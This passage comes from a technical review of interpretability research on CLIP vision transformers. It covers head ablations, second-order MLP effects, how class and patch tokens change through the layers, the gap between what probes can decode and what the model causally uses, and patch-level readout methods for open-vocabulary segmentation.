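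The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, in percent.

| Model | Location heads averaged out | Best of five random ablations | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 37.2 |

ViT-L/14 gains 25.2 points, but a lucky random choice of heads gains ten, so only about 15 points are clearly due to the labels. The labels look much less useful in the largest model, ViT-H/14, which gains 6.1 points.

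The separate results for each combination of bird and background show that removing the location heads did weaken the influence of the background in ViT-H/14. For landbirds, accuracy was originally 25.4 points lower on water than on land, and the ablation cut this gap to 10.1. For waterbirds, the gap between backgrounds fell from 32.6 points to 19.0. Worst-case accuracy stayed low because ViT-H/14 tends to answer "landbird" in general. Even on water, it recognized only 62.3% of waterbirds after the ablation, down from 69.8%.

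Labelling the heads by hand is a weak point of this method. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) call it laborious and often inconclusive, and they find background heads without using words. They take images whose background conflicts with the bird and compare which heads contribute most when CLIP answers wrongly and when it answers correctly. They classify the heads that are more prominent in the errors as background heads. They then replace the outputs of these heads with their averages and strengthen the bird's features in other heads. They report a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with earlier methods that need no training. That gain comes from both steps, so it does not measure the effect of removing heads alone.

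Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tested TextSpan labels more broadly, on six CLIP models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. For each head in the last four layers, they used ChatGPT to name the concept behind its top five descriptions. They then used three language models to check each description against that concept, and counted it as fitting only if all three marked it as a fit. In separate tests, they switched off the heads with five fitting descriptions and the heads with at most one by setting their attention weights to zero, which also changes the input to later layers.

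In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the consistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the inconsistent heads lowered it to 65.4%. Because the two groups may differ in size, Madasu and colleagues also switched off equal numbers of random heads, which lowered accuracy less than switching off the consistent ones.

The pattern has exceptions. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, removing the inconsistent heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%, while removing the consistent heads lowered it only to 78.9%. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, removing either group changed accuracy on that dataset by no more than about one point. Madasu and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the same information over more heads. A clear label is therefore a useful sign that a head matters, particularly in smaller models, but heads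 with unclear labels can matter too.

Some heads make the model perform worse. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the heads of a ViT-B CLIP one at a time and measured how well the model matched images with captions. Removing a single harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all such heads together raised it further.

Basile and colleagues kept only 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L (about 19 of 384) and no MLP terms. Without using labels, they chose the heads whose outputs correlated most with the full image vector. Average accuracy on the ten datasets was 71%, compared with 70% for the whole model and 33% for random heads. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 54% to 74%. When they trained a separate weight for every head, the average reached 84%. So the class token's sum can contain the information needed for a task while other terms in the sum obscure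 it.

Heads that respond to written text are a practical example. In a typographic attack, someone puts a misleading word on an object, and CLIP names the word instead of the object. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that zeroes the contributions of selected heads to the class stream and leaves the patch streams intact. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues also found letter-reading heads in late layers, but calls the behaviour of individual heads underexplored.

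### How MLPs act through later attention

The main objection to the layer ablations is that MLPs can matter even if their direct effect is small. What an MLP adds to a patch stream has no direct effect, but late attention layers can carry it to the class token.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured this path in 2024 with the second-order effect. Grouping their formula by attention head shows what each head carries:

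$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h s^{l',h}(I)\,u^{l',h}, \qquad s^{l',h}(I)=\sum_i p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_{0i}^{l',h}, \qquad u^{l',h}=P\,W_O^{l',h}W_V^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

The vector $u^{l',h}$ is the direction in the joint space that the neuron contributes to through a particular head. It depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every image. The number $s^{l',h}$ measures how much of that direction reaches the class token, and it is large when the neuron is active on patches the class token attends to. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on one patch and 0 everywhere else, $s^{l',h}$ is 1.2 for a head in which the class token gives that patch 40% of its attention, and 0.3 for a head in which it gives the patch 10%.

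Gandelsman and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's ViT-B/32, using averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their average did the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. The MLPs thus prepare content in the token streams that the late attention layers then carry to the class token.

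Each neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images. On the rest, replacing the effect with its average hardly changes accuracy, but doing so on just the 100 images where the effect is largest causes a significant drop. Averaging a neuron's effect over all images can therefore make it look unimportant when it matters a great deal for a few.

In layer 9, a single direction accounts for 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for its indirect effects. Replacing each neuron's second-order effect with its component along one direction, plus a constant, hardly lowered accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues could then describe each direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertible cars.

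The researchers used these combinations to predict CLIP's mistakes. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, they collected words from neurons that push the image vector from "dog" towards "deer". A language model put the words into captions about dogs, and an image generator turned the captions into pictures. After the researchers removed pictures that actually showed deer, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100. Words from random neurons caused 0.3 errors per 100 pictures, and words from the neurons' indirect effects caused 6.3. For four other pairs of classes, the method succeeded only 5 to 8 times out of 100, but it beat every alternative. The test runs the whole network on new pictures, so its support for the neuron descriptions doesn't depend on the formula's frozen attention weights.

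The evidence is weaker for larger models. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, averaging out second-order effects caused a smaller drop, spread over more layers. The measurements also don't isolate the patch streams, because the sum over $i$ includes the class token's own position. Removing the class token's attention to itself did little harm, which suggests that most of the effect comes through patches, but that result comes from OpenCLIP models, not OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

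Adding up all the heads can hide differences between them. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* makes this criticism and examines each neuron-head pair separately in a convolutional version of CLIP. With one direction per pair, the model kept its full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%, which follows algebraically because each pair contributes a varying number times a fixed vector. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron, which shows that different heads carry the same neuron's output in different directions. The vectors $u^{l',h}$ allow the same separation in a ViT.

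MLPs at the class token's position may also do more than their direct effect suggests. *Dyslexify* reports that attention layers seem to add information about written text to the class token in a form that a linear probe can read, while MLP layers remove or obscure it. An MLP that does this changes what later layers can use, even if its own term in the final sum looks nearly constant.

The second-order formula also omits how MLPs in the patch streams affect where the class token attends. An MLP can change its patch's key, and so change how much the class token attends to that patch. Gandelsman and colleagues left this effect for future work, so their figures cover only what MLPs add to the content that attention moves.

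## When each kind of token changes through the network

CLIP's late attention layers supply most of what distinguishes one image's vector from another's, but this doesn't show when the streams change. A layer can make a large update to a stream without making the image's label easier to read from it. The label can also be readable several blocks before it affects the output. Researchers have used different methods, mostly on models other than CLIP, to measure how large the updates are, when information becomes readable and when the model uses it, and the timings differ.

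### How large each update is

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the lengths of the two vectors that meet at each layer. One is the vector already in the stream, which a skip connection carries past the layer unchanged. The other is the layer's own output. Their norm ratio is

$$r = \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert f(z)\rVert}$$

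where $z$ is the vector in the stream and $f(z)$ is what the attention layer or MLP adds to it. At a ratio of 5, the layer adds a vector one fifth as long as the existing one. At a ratio below 1, the addition is longer than the whole vector it joins.

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, the class token's ratio was high in the first half of the network, so the class stream passed through those layers mostly unchanged. In the second half the ratio dropped, and the layers largely rewrote the stream. The patch tokens had large updates in the first half and small ones in the second. Raghu and colleagues found the same reversal in a supervised ViT-B/32 and report that the late changes to the class stream came mostly from MLPs.

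The network's design may partly explain this. Deeper blocks have fewer attention layers after them to carry a patch token's update to the class token, but an update to the class token can still change the output even in the last block.

The norm ratio ignores direction, which matters because LayerNorm rescales every vector before the next layer reads it. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $z$ and $f(z)$, and $r$ is above 1, adding them turns the stream by an angle $\theta$ with

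$$\tan\theta = \frac{\sin\varphi}{r+\cos\varphi}$$

At $r = 5$, a perpendicular update turns the stream by about 11°, while a parallel update only lengthens it.

Raghu and colleagues therefore checked their result with cosine similarity in ViT-B/16, but they describe the check in two ways. In the text, they compare the stream before a block with the block's output, but in the plot's caption, they compare the stream with only what the layer adds. If the update is perpendicular to the stream and $r = 5$, the first cosine is 0.98 and the second is 0.

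Both versions lead to the same conclusion. For patch tokens, the similarity is high in late layers, so those layers either leave the patch vector's direction nearly unchanged or add something parallel to it. For the class token, the similarity and the norm ratio are both low in late layers, so the updates change the class stream's direction and lengthen it.

Raghu and colleagues tested how much the skip connections matter by training new ViTs without them in one block. The layers before that block had very little CKA similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The similarity between early and late layers in a normal ViT thus depends on the streams carrying earlier content forward.

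CLIP's class token also changes where it attends near the middle of the network. *HERO* (2025) compares the class token's attention maps across layers, averaged over heads, on images from the MME benchmark. In CLIP's ViT-L, the maps from roughly layers 1 to 12 resemble each other, and so do those from layers 13 to 24. In its ViT-B, the division falls between layers 6 and 7. These divisions are about where Raghu and colleagues found the reversal in supervised ViTs, but attention maps don't show how large the resulting update is.

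### How far each token turns

More recent work measures the turning of each token directly. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, studied DINOv2-Giant with four registers, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images for their averages. All three kinds of token grow longer with depth in this model, so they divided each vector by its length and followed only its direction $\hat x_\ell$. The angular speed at layer $\ell$ is the angle between one layer's direction and the next:

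$$s_\ell = \arccos\big(\hat x_{\ell+1}\cdot \hat x_\ell\big)$$

In a plot of average angular speed, registers turn slowly after the early layers, patch tokens turn at an intermediate speed, and the class token turns sharply near the end. A second plot shows the cosine between each layer's direction and the final one. Registers approach their final direction first, patch tokens approach theirs more gradually, and the class token reaches its final direction only in the last layers. Late change in the class stream is therefore not limited to models trained on labels.

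Jacobs and colleagues also added a small random vector to a token at one layer and measured how far the token's final direction moved. Later additions had less effect on patch tokens but more on the class token. The growth in length may explain some of the patch result, since a disturbance of fixed size changes the direction of a longer vector less. It can't explain the class token's rising sensitivity, because growth in length would make the token less sensitive.

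They then fitted a linear model of the whole depth, separately for the class token, the average register and the average patch token. The method, dynamic mode decomposition, looks for one matrix $A$ that predicts each layer's direction from the previous one:

$$\hat x_{\ell+1} \approx A\,\hat x_\ell$$

$A$ has rank at most 10, so it can act on only ten independent directions. Its eigenvalues determine how long different components of the vector last. A component with eigenvalue 1 stays unchanged, while one with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks to about 35% of its size after ten layers. Complex eigenvalues add rotation.

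Nearly all the eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle, close to the positive real axis. The class token's eigenvalues are closest to 1, so in this fit its earlier state persists longest. The patch average has the strongest shrinkage and the widest spread of rotations, and the registers fall in between.

The class token's long memory seems at odds with its sharp turns in late layers, probably because a single matrix is fitted to all layers, including the long stretch where the class token hardly moves. The fit therefore describes the class token's typical step and is a poor guide to the few layers that change it most. The patch result is also limited, because averaging the patches removes the differences between them.

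When DINOv2's late layers do change the patch streams, however, they push many patches in similar directions. The coherence of the patch updates, which is their average cosine with the mean update, rises sharply and peaks late. Over the same layers, the effective number of dimensions in the updates falls to about six.

The angular speeds also jump at certain depths. Jacobs and colleagues had already divided the layers into phases by grouping neighbouring layers with similar token vectors, and the jumps line up with the boundaries between phases. In the smaller DINOv2 ViT-B, they tested whether layers in the same phase function similarly. Replacing a layer with another from its own phase preserved accuracy, while using one from a different phase made the model collapse.

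They also trained a substitute for this model in which one repeated block replaces layers 1–7, a second replaces layers 8–10 and a third replaces layers 11–12. Each block received the number of the layer it was replacing, so its computation could vary somewhat between repetitions. With a linear classifier on top, the substitute reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for the original.

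### When the label becomes readable

A stream can hold information about the label long before its largest updates. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested this in seven supervised ViTs by applying each model's final classifier to token vectors from earlier blocks. They scored each vector by the position of the correct class in the resulting ranking:

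$$\text{identifiability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

A score of 1 means the correct class ranked first. The average score rose through the blocks for both class and patch tokens in every model, with more variation among the patch tokens.

Identifiability can be high well before the classifier gets the answer right. *Lab Note*, an informal blog post from January 2026, repeats the measurement for the class token in a supervised ViT-B/16. At layer 5, identifiability is about 95%, but accuracy is only about 10%. With 1,000 classes, an identifiability of 95% means that about 50 wrong classes still rank above the correct one.

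Linear probes trained separately for each layer did much better than the final classifier on the same vectors. The early class stream therefore contains label information that the final classifier can't use well until later layers change its form. The layer at which the label can be decoded thus depends on which classifier is used.

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*) trained ImageNet probes at every layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They compared the class token with the average of the patch tokens, excluding patch tokens that develop, or could develop, extremely large norms and attract most of the attention. The patch average gave higher accuracy in the middle layers, and the class token overtook it only in the final layers.

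Raghu and colleagues found something similar in 2021 in a supervised ViT-B/32, using probes trained on ten images per class. The class token and the average of all tokens performed about equally until the last several layers, where the average stopped improving. Probes on individual patch tokens in the same model did very poorly, so neither comparison implies that a single patch token is as informative as the class token.

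### When the information affects the output

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions in a vector. Accuracy alone therefore cannot identify which direction, if any, the model uses. To find out, researchers have to change the vector and observe the output.

*Lab Note* tested whether the class stream's contents at a chosen layer are essential by shuffling the class tokens at that layer within random batches of 128 images, leaving the patch tokens in place and running the remaining layers. On average, a random shuffle leaves only one image in the batch with its own class token, so accuracy should collapse if those contents are essential.

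The post covers five models: a supervised ViT-B/16, a DeiT, a BEiT, DINOv2 ViT-B and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. In all five, a probe on the class token gradually became more accurate with depth. Shuffling the class tokens barely affected the models' accuracy until the last layers, even though the earlier class tokens already contained label information. The post includes a control in which the DeiT and DINOv2 classifiers use only the class token, since their usual versions also use other tokens. With this restriction, shuffling in the last layer reduced every model except CLIP to chance accuracy, which shows that the shuffle works.

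CLIP's own output is the projected class token, as Gandelsman and colleagues explain, so shuffling class tokens in the last layer would give most images another image's representation and ruin zero-shot classification. The post's claim that CLIP's class token is never used for readout is true only of the classifier in its experiment, a locally trained probe on the average of the patch tokens. The post also reports that a probe on the final class token beats this classifier.

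The experiment also gives some evidence about how information in CLIP's class stream affects the output. The information could stay in that stream, or it could pass into the patch streams through attention and return later. Shuffling never had much effect on the averaged patch tokens, so their label information seems to depend little on the class token. The classifier's poor accuracy makes this weak evidence, but it agrees with a 2023 result from Vilas and colleagues. When they removed the attention between patch tokens and the class token in a supervised ViT-B/32, the share of patch tokens with the correct class ranked first stayed the same.

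A more controlled experiment supports the post's result for the class token. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. They used activation patching, which copies a token's vector from one image's run into another's at the same layer. Probes could decode the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. But copying the class token from a two-object image into the run for a one-object image changed the prediction from 1 to 2 only in the final layers.

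Patch tokens had the opposite timing. Huang and Chang used a one-object image and a two-object image that shared an object, and copied only that object's middle-layer patch token from the two-object run into the one-object run. The prediction changed from 1 to 2, although the object looked the same in both images. The token must have carried some information about the rest of the image, yet probes could recover little of the exact count from such tokens.

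The count information in the patch token was also imprecise. When the source image had three objects, copying one object's token raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang checked the general pattern on 20 pairs of images, all from this artificial task.

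The swaps support the conclusion that the model can do without early information in class tokens, which is a narrower claim than the one in the blog post's title, that this information "is not used". After a swap, the patch tokens still hold the correct image's information, and later attention layers can write it into the class stream again. The norm ratios suggest that this works in supervised ViTs because the late updates are large compared with what the class stream already contains, even though the swapped-in vector stays in the sum. Accuracy can also miss some effects of a swap, since the scores can shift without changing which label comes first.

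No one has yet run the corresponding test on CLIP, which would swap class tokens at each depth and score the images with CLIP's own text comparison. CLIP's dependence on the class token probably comes late, because direct effects are concentrated in its last four attention layers. But direct effects alone can't confirm this, because an early class token can also influence later queries and so change which patches the class token attends to.

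### Why a large update can have little effect

Raghu and colleagues found that late MLPs in supervised ViTs make long updates. This is compatible with the finding that, in OpenCLIP, replacing every MLP's direct effect with its average across images lowers ImageNet accuracy by only about one to three points. The norm ratio measures the length of an update, whereas the ablation measures how much the update's variation between images matters.

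Suppose a class stream has only two coordinates (all numbers here are invented). The first is similar for every image, and the second is positive for cats and negative for dogs. Before the last block, the stream is (8, 0) for both a cat photo and a dog photo. The attention layer and the MLP then make these additions:

| Layer | Added for the cat | Added for the dog | Length | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
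| Attention | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MLP | (20, 0.5) | (20, −0.5) | 20.0 | 0.47 |

The final vectors are (29, 3.5) and (29, −3.5), so the photos are 7 apart on the coordinate that separates cats from dogs. The MLP's update is about six times as long as the attention layer's and twice as long as the vector it is added to, but replacing that update with its average, (20, 0), still leaves the photos 6 apart. Replacing the attention update with its average, (1, 0), while holding the MLP's fixed, leaves them only 1 apart.

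The MLP in this example also turns both class streams towards the shared coordinate, reducing the angle between the two photos' vectors from about 37° to about 14°. A layer can therefore have a large norm and greatly change the stream's direction while making images harder to tell apart.

The general rule follows from splitting an update $u$ into its average over images, $\bar u$, and the deviation from that average. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the mean over images,

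$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u-\bar u\rVert^2$$

The norm ratio depends on both the average and the deviations, while mean ablation removes only the deviations. For the MLP in the table, the average contributes 400 to the squared length of 400.25, and the deviations contribute 0.25. For the attention layer, the average contributes 1 to the squared length of 10, and the deviations contribute 9. Even a large deviation has little effect on classification if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the label scores.

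Long vectors with a nearly constant direction occur in vision transformers. *Bifocal* (2026), which studies image encoders for multimodal language models, traces large patch norms to a few coordinates that point in a direction shared across images. That finding is about whole patch vectors, not the updates that MLPs make to the class stream.

The explanation for the class stream combines findings from different models. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the MLPs' direct effects as close to constant in OpenCLIP, while Raghu and colleagues measured large MLP updates in the late layers of ViTs trained on labels. MLPs may do more of the classification in supervised ViTs than in CLIP.

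Vilas and colleagues have some evidence for this second possibility. In most of their supervised ViTs, MLPs in or near the next-to-last block strongly promoted particular classes. The neurons in these MLPs that responded most to a token promoted the correct class more often when the model classified the image correctly, so the MLPs' additions are not constant. But the measure is a share of all tokens, most of which are patches, so it may mainly reflect MLPs preparing patch streams for the last attention layer. The CLIP ablation doesn't test this indirect effect.

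A search found no norm-ratio measurements on CLIP's class stream, though some may exist. Measuring the average and spread of each MLP's update to that stream would show whether CLIP's MLPs add long, nearly constant vectors or make only small updates.

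## What a patch token holds and how to read it

All the image content in CLIP's class stream comes from the patch streams. To read a patch, a researcher must first choose a vector to represent it, and papers on CLIP use at least four. In one test on photographs, comparing patches with object names correctly named 11% of objects with one vector and 43% with another.

### Four vectors for the same patch

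All four vectors come from the last block, which is block 12 in ViT-B/16. Here $x_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{11})$ is the normalised state of patch $i$ as it enters the block, and $M_h = W_O^{12,h}W_V^{12,h}$ is the matrix that maps such a vector to what head $h$ passes on. The MLP's output at position $i$ is $m_i$.

| Vector | Formula | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Patch state | $z_i^{12} = z_i^{11} + a_i + m_i$ | Everything added to stream $i$ |
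| Value vector | $\sum_h M_h x_i$ | Patch $i$ alone |
| Attention output | $a_i = \sum_h\sum_{j=0}^{196}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\,M_h x_j$ | All positions, weighted by patch $i$'s attention |
| Patch-to-class contribution | $c_i = \sum_h \alpha_{0i}^{h}\,M_h x_i$ | Patch $i$ alone, weighted by the class token's attention |

The projection $P$ maps each of these vectors to the joint space, usually after the final LayerNorm. The contribution is the part of the class token's final state that one patch adds through the last attention layer.

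The value vector and the contribution combine the same terms, only with different weights. If the layer had a single head, they would point in the same direction and so have the same cosine with every text vector. With twelve heads, they can point in different directions because the class token may attend to a patch strongly in one head and weakly in another.

Suppose a patch shows a dog's leg on grass, and the layer has two heads (all numbers are invented). The first head's value is (2, 1) along a "dog" axis and a "grass" axis, and the second's is (0, 4). Their sum is (2, 5), which is closer to "grass". If the class token gives the patch a weight of 0.20 in the first head and 0.02 in the second, the patch's contribution to the class token is (0.40, 0.28), which is closer to "dog". The class token's attention affects both which part of the patch's content it receives and how much.

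### Which patch vectors the loss reaches

As the wiring of the network implies, CLIP's loss can't reach the patch vectors that leave block 12. Writing out the image vector shows which parts of the block training does fit for patches:

$$f(I) = P\,\mathrm{LN}\big(z_0^{11} + a_0 + m_0\big), \qquad a_0 = \sum_h\sum_{j=0}^{196}\alpha_{0j}^{h}\,M_h x_j$$

Within block 12, patch $i$ affects this formula only through its key and value, both computed from $x_i$. The formula does not include $a_i$ and $m_i$, the block's additions to the patch stream. Patch queries in this block don't affect CLIP's output, so training adjusts the block's query matrix only for the class token.

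Training shapes the patch states that enter block 12 so that the matrices $M_h$ can turn them into something useful for the class stream. But the loss never applies $P$ directly to a patch state entering or leaving the block, so any match between patch states and text is a by-product.

In 2023, Vilas and colleagues found signs of this wiring in supervised ViTs. They compared each layer's top-ranked class with the top-ranked class in the stream after that layer. In most of the models with a class token, agreement between the MLP and the stream peaked in the next-to-last block. In a model that averages its patch tokens instead, it peaked in the last block, where the MLP's patch updates can still reach the output.

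Final patch states can be readable even when no loss reaches them during training. In the same study, the classifier of a supervised ViT-B/32 ranked the image's correct class first for 61% of last-block patch tokens, although no loss had reached those vectors. The figure was 73% for a ViT-L/16, but only 52% for the model that averages its patches, where the loss does reach them. So the lack of training alone doesn't explain CLIP's poor results.

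### Reading objects from patches in COCO

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used the COCO box test described earlier to compare these vectors. The test averages the patch vectors inside an object's box and finds the category name closest to that average. They call the share of correct names region accuracy. COCO has 80 object categories, so guessing would give about 1.3%.

Region accuracy doesn't measure whether the content is in the right place, because it uses only patches inside the box. Liu and colleagues also measured pointing accuracy, which is how often the patch that best matches the object's name lies inside the box. A random guess succeeds more often on this measure for large objects than for small ones. The table gives both measures in percent.

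| Vector | ViT-B/16, region | ViT-B/16, pointing | ViT-L/14, region | ViT-L/14, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch state | 11.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Value vector, last block | 8.4 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 26.4 |
| Contribution, fourth block from the end | 7.9 | 38.4 | 35.8 | 60.8 |
| Contribution, third from the end | 25.5 | 60.9 | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| Contribution, second from the end | 37.0 | 62.7 | 42.8 | 64.9 |
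| Contribution, last block | 43.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 68.9 |

Last-block contributions have about four times the region accuracy of final patch states in ViT-B/16, and more than five times in ViT-L/14. The ratio is higher in the larger model because its patch states are less accurate and its contributions are more accurate than those of the smaller model.

Liu and colleagues also compared the average response to the object's name inside and outside the box. For final patch states, the average was slightly lower inside the box in both models (by 0.042 and 0.048), so patches on the object matched its name a little less well than the rest of the picture did. For last-block contributions, the average was higher inside the box, by 0.275 and 0.287.

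These tests measure both what a patch holds and how much the class token attends to it. A contribution includes the class token's attention weights, so patches with high weights dominate the average over a box. Liu and colleagues take the gap between value vectors and contributions as a sign that this attention favors the patch content best aligned with text. That is plausible, but the table doesn't separate the effect of weighting some heads more than others from the effect of weighting some patches more than others.

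### What the last block adds and hides

Liu and colleagues read the patch streams at each step inside the last block to find where the patch states do worse. They applied CLIP's final LayerNorm and projection to each vector separately.

| Vector at the patch's own position | ViT-B/16, region | ViT-B/16, pointing | ViT-L/14, region | ViT-L/14, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | 5.2 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
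| Attention output | 35.7 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 55.5 |
| Input plus attention output | 15.1 | 19.2 | 9.9 | 13.8 |
| MLP output | 0.4 | 26.2 | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Final state | 11.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Final state with averaged MLP output | 10.6 | 18.1 | 8.7 | 13.6 |

Region accuracy falls when the attention output is added to the block's input, and the fall is larger in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/16. In both models, the addition also removes nearly all of the gain in pointing accuracy. The MLP then lowers region accuracy a little further.

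The attention output at a patch position matches text far better than the block's input does because, unlike the input, it has passed through the matrices $M_h$. Training fitted these matrices to produce vectors for the class stream, and hence for $P$. One would expect the opposite result from the training signal alone, since the input is trained and the attention output at a patch position isn't.

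The last row of the table tests whether differences between the patches' MLP outputs degrade the patch states. Liu and colleagues removed those differences by replacing each patch's MLP output with the average over all patches in the image, then adding it to the stream as usual. This did not improve region accuracy, which fell from 11.3% to 10.6% in ViT-B/16 and stayed at 8.7% in ViT-L/14.

The replacement rules out patch-specific MLP output as the main cause. The MLP's shared output remains, and it may well explain the small fall from 15.1% to about 11%. The large fall happens before the MLP acts.

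A patch state can contain the information even when it scores low here. The attention layer's only input is the vectors that enter the block, and a patch's contribution depends only on that patch's own state and the class token's attention weights. If 43.1% of objects can be named correctly from the contributions from one box, much of the information needed to name them must already be in states that score 5.2%. The attention layer converts it into a form readable with $P$ and the text vectors.

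A text comparison can miss content in two simple ways. First, the projection $P$ can discard it. In ViT-B/16, $P$ maps 768 numbers to 512, so at least 256 independent directions in the normalised vector have no effect on the result. Second, a large offset shared by all patches can hide the differences between them. Suppose the attention output gives one patch a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "chair", and gives another patch 1 and 3. If the rest of the stream adds 0 to the "cat" score and 8 to the "chair" score of both patches, both come out as "chair". A linear probe could learn to subtract the 8, but a comparison with fixed text vectors can't.

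### Methods that change the last block

Researchers who wanted to segment images with CLIP ran into this problem years earlier. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area covered by either, averaged over all classes. A perfect score is 100.

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, introduced a method called MaskCLIP, which needs no extra training. It drops the queries and keys of the last attention layer, so each patch keeps its own value vector instead of an average over all positions. For a ViT, the method still adds the block's input back:

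$$\text{MaskCLIP readout at patch } i:\quad z_i^{11} + \sum_h M_h x_i$$

This raised the mIoU of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 9.0 to 21.7 on PASCAL Context and from 4.3 to 12.5 on COCO-Stuff. Zhou and colleagues argue that the unmodified layer fails because pre-training fits only the query that produces the global image vector. The patches' own queries are not trained, so they won't necessarily pick out the positions that would help describe those patches. The values are a safer choice because CLIP's image vector is built from them.

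The keys are also trained, and Zhou and colleagues had patches with similar keys share predictions. This raised the score on PASCAL Context from 21.7 to 23.9, though in one of their examples the method labelled the whole image as a horse.

They also fine-tuned CLIP's image network for segmentation in the standard way. The resulting models did well on classes with training labels and badly on all others. The match between CLIP's image and text vectors seems easy to damage, which is a good reason to keep the weights frozen.

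MaskCLIP keeps the residual connection, which adds the block's input to the attention output. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identified this connection as the main source of noise. On COCO-Stuff with ViT-B/16, the last block's input alone scored an mIoU of 0.01, the attention output alone scored 11.6, and their sum scored 4.4. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on COCO using different measures.

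ClearCLIP uses the attention output alone and discards both the residual and the MLP. It also replaces the usual attention weights with ones that compare queries with queries:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot q_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

Each patch then averages the values of patches whose queries resemble its own. This smooths the segmentation map without requiring a patch's query to match the right keys.

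The two changes help about equally. Unmodified ViT-B/16 averages 12.6 over five datasets. Changing only the attention weights raises this to 27.3, removing only the residual and the MLP raises it to 27.6, and doing both raises it to 37.5. Removing the MLP but keeping the residual doesn't help, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the final MLP causes little of the damage.

Lan and colleagues attribute the harm to a few coordinates with very large values. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the largest values in the patch streams grow with depth and become nearly 90 times higher than in earlier layers. Most patches peak in the same few coordinates, so their vectors point in similar directions and are hard to distinguish by cosine similarity. They found no such growth in DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also trains on images without text.

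They conclude from this comparison that training on image-caption pairs favours a global direction over local detail. The models also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the pattern. The effect on the readout is clearer because Lan and colleagues tested it directly. When they multiplied the attention output by increasingly large factors before adding the residual, segmentation improved for every kind of attention they tried.

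MaskCLIP's gain may also come from making the attention output longer relative to the residual. Averaging value vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, and MaskCLIP skips the average. Lan and colleagues think this effect, rather than better use of position, accounts for most of the improvement in ViT-B/16. I think both explanations have some support, since changing the attention weights still adds ten points after the residual is removed.

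The residual matters more in ViT-L/14, where its norm is much larger. The next table gives average mIoU on the five datasets without a background class.

| Method | Change to the last block | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | None | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | Each patch keeps its own value | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| ClearCLIP | Query-query attention, no residual, no MLP | 37.5 | 34.5 |
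| TraceCLIP | As ClearCLIP, with attention adjusted by contributions | 39.8 | 39.0 |

The MaskCLIP figures here come from later evaluations with different settings, so they don't match those Zhou and colleagues reported. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still uses the method's value-only last block as a reference setting and describes it as widely adopted.

TraceCLIP, the method that Liu and colleagues built on their tests, uses contributions to decide which patches should share content. It first gives each patch the label that best matches its contribution, with a confidence $p_i$. Moving between neighbouring patches on the grid then costs

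$$w_{ij} = 1 + \beta\,d_{ij}\min(p_i,p_j)$$

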